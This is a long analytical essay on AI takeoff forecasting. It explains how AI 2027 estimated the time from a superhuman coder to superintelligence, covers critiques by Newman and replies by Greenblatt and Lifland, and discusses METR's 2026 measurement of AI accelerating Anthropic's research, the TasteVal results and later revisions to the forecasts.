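Nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency separate an SAR from superintelligence (ASI). Suppose it takes twenty, a roughly millionfold improvement that would take seven and a half years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. The table again assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4 months with the initial number of chips, and it leaves out minimum generation time. In the last row, the number of experiments limits research, so extra AI researchers don't help. Training runs in that row stay the same size, so new chips allow more experiments.

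| Case | Gap with fixed chips | Gap if chips double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, AI labour can replace compute | 19 months | 11 months |
| r = 1, AI labour can replace compute | 6.7 years | 22 months |
| r = 0.7, AI labour can replace compute | About 370 years | 5 years |
| r = 1.5, experiments limit research | Thousands of years | 7.5 years |

If the chip supply stays fixed, a modest change in r can lengthen the gap from months to centuries, and the best estimates of r are consistent with both. If the chip supply keeps growing, the gap ranges from under a year to 7.5 years. Someone who thinks the software loop will fizzle therefore needs another reason to expect a gap of decades, such as chip growth stopping or software progress reaching a limit before superintelligence.

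Every figure in the fixed-chip column also scales with the length of the first doubling. If the arrival of the SAR cuts that doubling from 4 months to 1, the gap at r = 1 falls from 6.7 years to 20 months without any further acceleration. A large initial speedup can therefore produce a short takeoff even if r is not above 1. If experiments are the bottleneck, an r above 1 is not enough to produce one.

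## How does AI 2027 get from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year?

In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, research that would take humans alone more than a century takes about one calendar year. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the takeoff into three stages: from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from SIAR to superintelligence (ASI). For each stage, they estimated how long it would take humans alone and the progress multiplier at its start and end. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has since replaced this forecast.

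The table gives their inputs and results. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on either side.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
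| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

Besides the March 2027 start, the later dates assume that the company gets no more chips during takeoff, either for training or for experiments.

### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities for what an SC would still need to become an SAR:

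- **Nothing (15%).** The first SC is already an SAR, or very close to one.
- **New training environments (25%).** The AI might practise managing a team of SCs or predicting the results of experiments, using no more compute than the SC's own training did. Human engineers would need about 2 years to build these environments.
- **New environments and much more compute (30%).** With no new chips, researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which would take about 5 years.
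- **A scientific advance (30%).** Research may require an AI that learns from far less data, or a way to grade research as reliably as tests grade code. This would also take about 5 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect years rather than decades because game-playing AI overcame many similar barriers in the preceding decade.

They approximated the last three cases with a single distribution whose median is 4 years.

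The 19 years for the second stage come from an assumption of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure effort in cumulative research-years and assume that each doubling of the total improves the AI's research skill by the same factor. They put the total at 10 years when AI first matches the company's median researcher, and guess that humans alone would need 5 more years to bring it level with the best. Going from 10 to 15 is 0.58 doublings. A SIAR is defined as twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so reaching it takes twice as many doublings, or 1.17. The total therefore has to rise from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 more years.

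This answer is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years. If the guess were 10 years, the second stage would take 60 years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the guess was 1 to 25 years, which produces the 2.3 to 380 years in the table. The median case also implies returns to research effort (r) of about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2. The difference arises mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to abilities that older algorithms might never reach with any amount of compute.

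The 95-year estimate for the last stage uses the same rule. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, said in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that he could not interpret the argument for this figure, and Lifland explained it in a comment. If N is the number of doublings from SAR to SIAR, Lifland guessed that reaching ASI would take another 0.75N because an ASI has to stand out from its whole field rather than from one company's staff. He added 0.5N for extending that lead from AI research to every other cognitive task, assuming many of the skills carry over. He then raised the total from 1.25N to 1.5N because returns should fall as software improves. With N at 1.17, the stock of research has to grow from 34 years to about 114, which takes 80 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which lets the inputs vary, gave the median of 95.

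In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland called the human-only times probably the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the ideas and Lifland extrapolated them to the later milestones.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make coding about 100 times as fast. To estimate how much that would speed up research as a whole, they multiplied five effects:

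| Effect of very fast, cheap coding | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 |

As an example of the first effect, a team with a fifth of the company's chips might go only 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them today, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the team could go nearly five times as fast.

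Together the effects give 5.8x. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5x, partly because the same method gave 417x for an SAR, which they thought was too high. For the SAR they relied instead on two calculations based on surveys.

In the first calculation, every researcher works 30 times as fast, and so has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. From small informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a tenth of the compute would cut a frontier researcher's pace to 40% of normal, and extrapolated that a thirtieth would cut it to 22%. That reduces the 30x speedup to about 7x. (Their extrapolation formula gives 26%, or nearly 8x.) They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for all of them being as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the lack of diversity among copies, which gave 26x.

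The second calculation starts from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked how fast AI would progress if each employee had 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed, and the typical answer was about five times the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from training compute, which the speedup would not affect. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for quality and got 24x.

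Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, all friends of the forecasters. Their median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of this, 2.5, reasoning that a real company's staff is already halfway between the two.

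The later multipliers extrapolate the survey results beyond the human range. Respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. Since a SIAR is two such steps above the best human, Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 and rounded the result to 10, which gave a speedup of 250x. An ASI is another 1.25 of these larger jumps ahead. That would multiply the speedup by 18, but they reduced the multiplier to 8 to allow for falling returns and got 2,000x. They extrapolate this far because they see no sharply diminishing returns among the best human researchers, and no reason why people should be close to the limits of intelligence.

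### From the inputs to a year

The conversion formula given earlier turns each human-only time into calendar time:

| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Gap from the formula | Published median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |
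| Sum | 118 years | | 10.3 months | 9.1 months |

According to a footnote to the forecast, the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones, but it isn't clear from the footnote whether it rises with time or with the amount of work done. The formula is based on work done. The published gaps for the last two stages suggest that the simulation was too, since an exponential rise over time would give gaps of 2.3 and 1.4 months. The first stage differs mostly because the table leaves out the 15% chance that it takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to a little over 3 years and the gap to about 4 months.

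The calculation is still an approximation because it adds medians, and the published median for the whole takeoff, about 13 months, is longer than either sum. The stages can run late by much more than they can finish early. The final stage, for example, could finish less than two months early or decades late.

The first stage contains about 3% of the human work but takes nearly half the calendar time in the formula. The total time depends little on the final multiplier of 2,000x. If the multiplier stopped rising at 250x, the three stages would take 13 months instead of 10. If it stopped at 25x, they would take about five years, because nearly all the human work comes after the SAR. A takeoff of about a year therefore requires AI to become a much better researcher than any human, but doesn't require the highest speedups in the table.

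### The scenario, the median and the range

The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder and four months before the forecast's median of April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they had fixed the order of events in the story. Lifland told AXRP that making the fictional takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but it served mainly to explain the reasoning. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, put superintelligence in "early 2028" in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*.

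Even the April 2028 date was earlier than Lifland expected, because it is based on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and Lifland's median for that was 2030 at the time. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when it was published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland gave a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario.

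If a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. One chart confused Newman because the probability seemed to fall to zero around 2032. Other readers pointed out that the curve shows the probability per year. A probability well under 1% a year is almost invisible on the chart, but over enough years it adds up to the 10% or more that lies beyond 2100.

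All of this spread comes from uncertainty about how long humans alone would take, because Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't get to modeling uncertainty in the multipliers. At the upper end of the estimate for the last stage, humans alone would need a million years, which is still about 1,700 calendar years with a multiplier rising from 250x to 2,000x. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this upper end was probably too high.

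Assuming that the number of chips stays fixed also lengthens the tail, since companies would have more than 70 years to build more chips in a takeoff lasting until 2100. But the middle of the range is probably too narrow. The forecast gives no weight to the possibility that all the multipliers are half as large, which would make each stage take twice as long.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters' combined median was 0.55 years for the first stage and 1 year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast. They expected the second stage to require 11.5 years of human-only work, rather than the main forecast's 19, but to take over three times as long. They must therefore have assumed much smaller speedups, or delays that faster research would not remove.

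### Newman's critique and the replies

Newman considered the forecast the best-researched case for an early date, but not strong evidence for any particular year. He objected that most of its guesses are chained in series, so confidence in the final date should be much lower than confidence in any one step. The derivations support his objection, since the 19 years and the 95 years both depend on the guess of 5 years for reaching the level of the best researchers, and the 250x and 2,000x are both multiples of the 25x.

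Newman's main objection was based on Amdahl's law. AI research involves many activities, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. Suppose it consists of 200 activities and AI gives no help with ten of them, which together make up 1% of the work. Progress can then be at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that an AI could make up for a slow step by choosing better experiments. If it picks experiments three times as valuable, progress can triple even though running them takes as long as before. Newman replied that not every bottleneck would be so easy to work around, and that a 2,000x speedup would be possible only if almost none remained.

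Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the definitions rule out such exceptions. An SAR has to do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise hold it back, and it works 30 times as fast. In Newman's example, an SAR that only matched humans at the ten difficult activities would still finish them 30 times sooner, raising the limit from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt also imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast. He would expect mathematics to progress more than a thousand times as fast, even though it also has many kinds of task. AI research differs because it needs experiments, so he thinks any case against large multipliers has to be about compute.

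Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he wrote that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, when the milestone covers nearly everything that goes into building better models. He withdrew the argument that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a broader milestone is also harder to reach, so he said he might raise his estimates of the human-only times. To Newman, 1.5 to 10 years of human work from SC to SAR seemed unreasonably short if an SAR has to be better than people at almost everything, as Greenblatt believed. Leaving a difficult activity out of the definition would lower the multiplier, and including it would lengthen the human-only time, so the gap between the milestones grows either way.

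Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Newman's third objection was that the evidence came from a narrow set of tasks. The benchmarks behind the forecast are mostly tidy software problems with clear answers, and AI has often done much better on such tests than in real work. Greenblatt replied that the benchmarks affect only the date of the superhuman coder, not the takeoff after it. That is correct about the calculation, which uses no benchmarks for the three takeoff stages, but it also means those stages have even less data behind them than the superhuman coder date.

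Lifland argued instead that coding projects that take a person months have few intermediate results that can be checked automatically, and often have vague goals. An AI that can complete them must therefore have already learned much of the judgement that other kinds of work require. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder (SC) would be close to a general AI. If so, the stages after the SC could be short, but the SC itself would be harder to build and might arrive later.

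He also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Lifland pointed out that his own forecasts had erred by expecting AI to take too long. Three years earlier his median date for AGI had been around 2060, and it was now about 2031. Newman accepted the recent record as a reason not to apply the law, though the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness still bothered him.

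In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman questioned the 5x multiplier for the SC. Engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, and progress also depends on chips and data, so automating 80% of an engineer's work would speed up research by much less than five times. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a much stronger system that makes coding 100 times as fast, but their 5x still depends on guesses about how much compute it would save. Lowering the multiplier to 2.5x, with the other inputs unchanged, lengthens the first stage from 4.8 months to 7.5, so a lower figure for the SC alone would not rule out a takeoff of about a year.

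Newman's doubt that AI could advance this fast without feedback from the real world could matter more. Waymo, the self-driving car company, rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco and only then discovered that its cars honked at one another all night. *AI 2027* leaves no time for such discoveries. AI has to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. If any stage needs a year of real-world use, faster research would not shorten that year, and the takeoff would last about twice as long as the forecast's median.

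## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *AI 2027*, takeoff begins when AI software is improving five times as fast as it would without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess that figure in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at Anthropic for METR to try to measure its effect from inside the company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that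 METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how those models performed.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how to look for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

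METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

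Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace, could explain the data on public models alone. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more likely, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

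Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They based this partly on evidence they could not publish, and said they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x. METR also calculated a 1.97x acceleration from one indicator in a private Anthropic report, although the company had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling its pace. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

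METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

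These figures give a rough progress multiplier to compare with *AI 2027*'s. If AI provides 80% of the increase needed to double the pace of progress, the overall pace rises from 1x to 1.8x. Assuming better software and more training compute would contribute equally to progress without AI, this means AI is making software improve about 2.6 times as fast. An overall pace of 1.3x would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.5, and a pace of 3x to about 4.2. All of these multipliers are below 5x, so METR's assessment concerns the period before *AI 2027*'s first milestone, the superhuman coder (SC).

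### Redactions and bottlenecks

Anthropic's redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing it in full might therefore not settle how large the acceleration is.

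*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The supporting analysis is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it examined them. The finding also covers a period in which people still do much of the research, so METR could have missed a bottleneck that appears only when AI does nearly all of it. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

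### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling each engineer's output

If an engineer spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. AI progress speeds up by even less than that.

The table follows the simple model Cotra uses, in which research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. It again assumes that software supplies half of progress and that compute grows at its usual rate.

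| Speedup in researchers' whole job | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x |

Making researchers nine times as fast is enough to double the pace of progress at first. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep the pace doubled. Cotra gets the estimate of about tenfold by allowing for several months of this rising need.

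Reports of AI's effect on individual productivity vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. In October, Anthropic staff put their own speedup from the best internal model at an average of 12x in informal Slack emoji polls. Under the table's assumptions, 12x would mean an overall speedup of 2.2x, close to METR's estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and the shares used in the table are also guesses.

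The calculation could also overstate AI's contribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input.

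Tadepalli uses an equation from Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To triple software progress through labour alone, researchers would have to be about 7.4 times as productive. If experiment compute also triples relative to its usual growth, they would need to be only three times as productive.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result, a doubling of the pace of progress from extra labour, rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, on which more labour achieves very little without faster growth in compute. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic also increased its experiment compute. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms may pay off only at larger training scales. He considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research,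 but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

### Coding is ahead of research judgement

METR's wider capability update, published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, tested public models on tasks that skilled people had also attempted. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks than METR had used before, and more open-ended ones. In METR's earlier chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. In the update, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

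When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that works best when software can check the answer.

The coding results mainly help estimate when an automated coder (AC) or a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive, while the failed evaluation designs are relevant to the next stage, from SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If coding keeps improving quickly but judgement does not, the SC will arrive early and getting from SC to SAR will take longer.

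### Can AI choose experiments as well as experts?

Research taste, the main thing an SC lacks, is hard to test separately from coding ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by having a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, do the coding in every run. The model being tested proposes an experiment, receives a report of the result and decides what to try next. It has 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to get the best score it can. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist adversarial prompts.

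Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant experience and paid them to read up for 4 to 16 hours before starting their tasks. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same compute, but without AI help in choosing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main measure is how much less compute a model needs than an expert to reach the same score. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x), which is like reaching the expert's final score after about 17 hours instead of 40. The best models' figure has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

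The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration. Models are quickly learning to reach an expert's result with less compute, but are improving more slowly at going beyond it. The slower trend may be the better guide to progress after an SAR, when AI would have to make discoveries that the best people could not.

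Taste that keeps improving could ease the compute bottleneck. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's current model to illustrate this, the chance that improving taste alone would sustain an accelerating takeoff rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence (ASI) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste would improve as fast in frontier research as it does on their tasks.

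Frontier research is messier than these tasks, which fit on one chip, take little time to score and come with a reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks from Claude Opus 5.0, its figure fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The experts had known the scoring method, so 0.54x understates how the model would compare with them on equal terms, and four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. But the same proportional drop would take Opus 5.5 from 2.3x to about 1.1x, roughly level with the experts.

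Models were also worse at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts. But TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about the scientific advance that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an SAR might require.

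TasteVal also gives every participant the problem to solve, whereas an SAR would have to choose its own. Anthropic has a separate test of this skill, called TASTE, in which models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Researchers agree with the test's preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, against 50% for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, and because its standard is people's opinions, it cannot show whether the preferred projects would have succeeded.

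### What would show acceleration or stalling?

All these findings come from a period when people still direct the research and companies keep adding chips. They help estimate how close AI is to an SAR, but nobody can yet observe the returns to research effort (r) after that point. Several measurements could give earlier warning.

The simplest further evidence would be another year of capability scores. Epoch AI's tests for acceleration compare several shapes of trend, including a straight line with one bend and curves that keep getting steeper. A single bend would suggest that AI had given research a lasting but limited boost, while a steepening curve would suggest that the boost was growing. METR has only about a year of data since the pace changed, which is a short time for telling these apart.

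The scores would be more informative alongside regular measurements of researchers' productivity and experiment compute. In the model behind the table above, researchers who became 25 times as fast would raise the overall pace to 3x. If they did become that fast and the pace stayed at 2x, either ideas would be getting harder to find or experiments would be holding research back. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose could distinguish between these explanations. If extra compute helped teams much more than extra labour did, experiments would be the bottleneck.

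A company could measure software progress by training a new model every few months with its latest methods and the same amount of compute, so that any gains between models came from better methods alone. If those gains accelerated while experiment compute also stayed fixed, that would be direct evidence of an r above 1. If they slowed even as AI took over more of the research, the software loop would probably be too weak to sustain a fast takeoff without more chips.

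## How have AI 2027's authors revised the gap since?

Since publishing *AI 2027*, its authors have revised the date of automated coding more often than the length of the takeoff that follows. In December 2025 they moved the coding date several years later and lengthened the takeoff. In April and August 2026 they moved the coding date earlier and kept the takeoff roughly the same length. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led them to expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, possibly with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in the same year.

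### The model of December 2025

*AI 2027* came with one forecast for the superhuman coder (SC) and another for the takeoff. The AI Futures Project replaced both with a single model of a leading company's research. Each simulated run produces dates for all the milestones, which also gives the gaps between them.

The model's first stage, which ends with the automated coder (AC), extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can handle coding tasks of the length the forecaster thinks an AC would need to handle. Slower growth in compute and staff slows the trend, and AI's help with research speeds it up. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. Assuming a plain exponential trend instead, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, moved the forecast for the AC from 2029 to 2034.

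The second stage, from AC to SAR, is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good research taste when the AC arrives, or if that taste improves quickly.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Further improvements in coding matter less and less, because experiment compute limits how much code is worth writing. Better taste in choosing experiments still helps, since it yields more progress from the same chips. In some runs, superintelligence (ASI) follows the SAR within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs many more chips to reach ASI.

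### Would better taste alone accelerate progress?

To see whether the third stage feeds on itself, the modellers imagine a company with an SAR whose chips and coding ability stay fixed while its AI's research taste keeps improving. They then ask how long the speedup from AI takes to double, and how long it takes to double again:

b = length of one doubling / length of the doubling before it.

If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The modellers call this a "taste-only singularity". Three estimates determine b: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI gains taste as its general abilities improve, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

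In the *AI 2027* forecast, b followed from the returns to research effort (r):

b = 2^(1/r − 1).

The forecast used different values of r in different places, which gave a b of 0.64 to 0.78, so each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, the quantity that replaces 1/r is 0.315/0.248, or 1.27. That makes b about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

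If the first doubling takes 4 months, five doublings take 11 months when b is 0.7 and 30 months when it is 1.2. Both figures leave out new chips and better coding, which shorten the takeoff in the full model.

The model's runs vary widely around the median. Progress accelerates from taste alone in 38% of runs, and in 17% it does so at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff from SC to ASI is as fast as *AI 2027*'s median of about 13 months. That chance is far higher than 17% because growing compute can make up for a weaker feedback loop from taste.

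Growing compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, since a company whose software loop dies out can wait for more chips.

### What moved in December 2025

With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives. The old model had in effect assumed that a constant 2x boost from AI would double the rate of progress forever, even though ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input each added about a year.

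The gap lengthened mainly because the modellers lowered their estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. They based the new estimate on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures. This is a better basis than the intuition behind the old human-only times, but progress at other skills may be a poor guide to progress at choosing experiments.

Lifland thought the model put the AC too early and the later milestones too late. He adjusted the model's median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. His reasons were that unknown mistakes had made the previous model's dates too early, and that training data might run short. In January 2026, he gave January 2035 as his median for TED-AI, about a year and a half before the model's date. This left about two and a half years between his medians for the AC and TED-AI,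 compared with more than five in the model.

Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model does because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with vast numbers of AI researchers could also turn to research that needs less compute. The model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more because new chip factories take time to have an effect.

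Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs, though he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one parameter, and he expected little such evidence within a year.

### Early dates and fast takeoffs

An early SC makes a fast takeoff more likely in the model. Among runs that reach the SC in 2027, 35% have a lower b than *AI 2027*'s, about twice the share among all runs.

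Kokotajlo doubts the link between earlier coding automation and a shorter gap, since companies that automate coding late will have far more chips. If the link holds, evidence that coding will be automated sooner should also shorten the expected gap. Otherwise, it should move every milestone earlier by about the same amount.

### The revisions of 2026

The table gives the main forecasts since December 2025. Dates are medians unless the entry gives a probability.

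| Forecaster | Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | AC | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | ASI | 30% within one year of AC, 60% within three |
| Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI | January 2035 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | AC | Mid-2030 |
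| Lifland | April 2026 | TED-AI | About a year and a half earlier than before |
| Halstead | August 2026 | AC | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| All authors of the November update | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| All authors of the November update | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Nearly all the evidence that moved the forecasts in April was about coding. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one (both measured at an 80% success rate). On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the arrival of an AC forward by about six months.

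The AI Futures Project made only minor changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff settings, which sped up his takeoff slightly. The medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half, roughly as much as the medians for the AC, so the gap between them hardly changed.

A cruder method compares real progress with the scenario and stretches the whole timeline to match, which changes both the date and the gap. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable indicators were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of a year. By July the estimated pace was 75%, which would put the AC in mid-2027.

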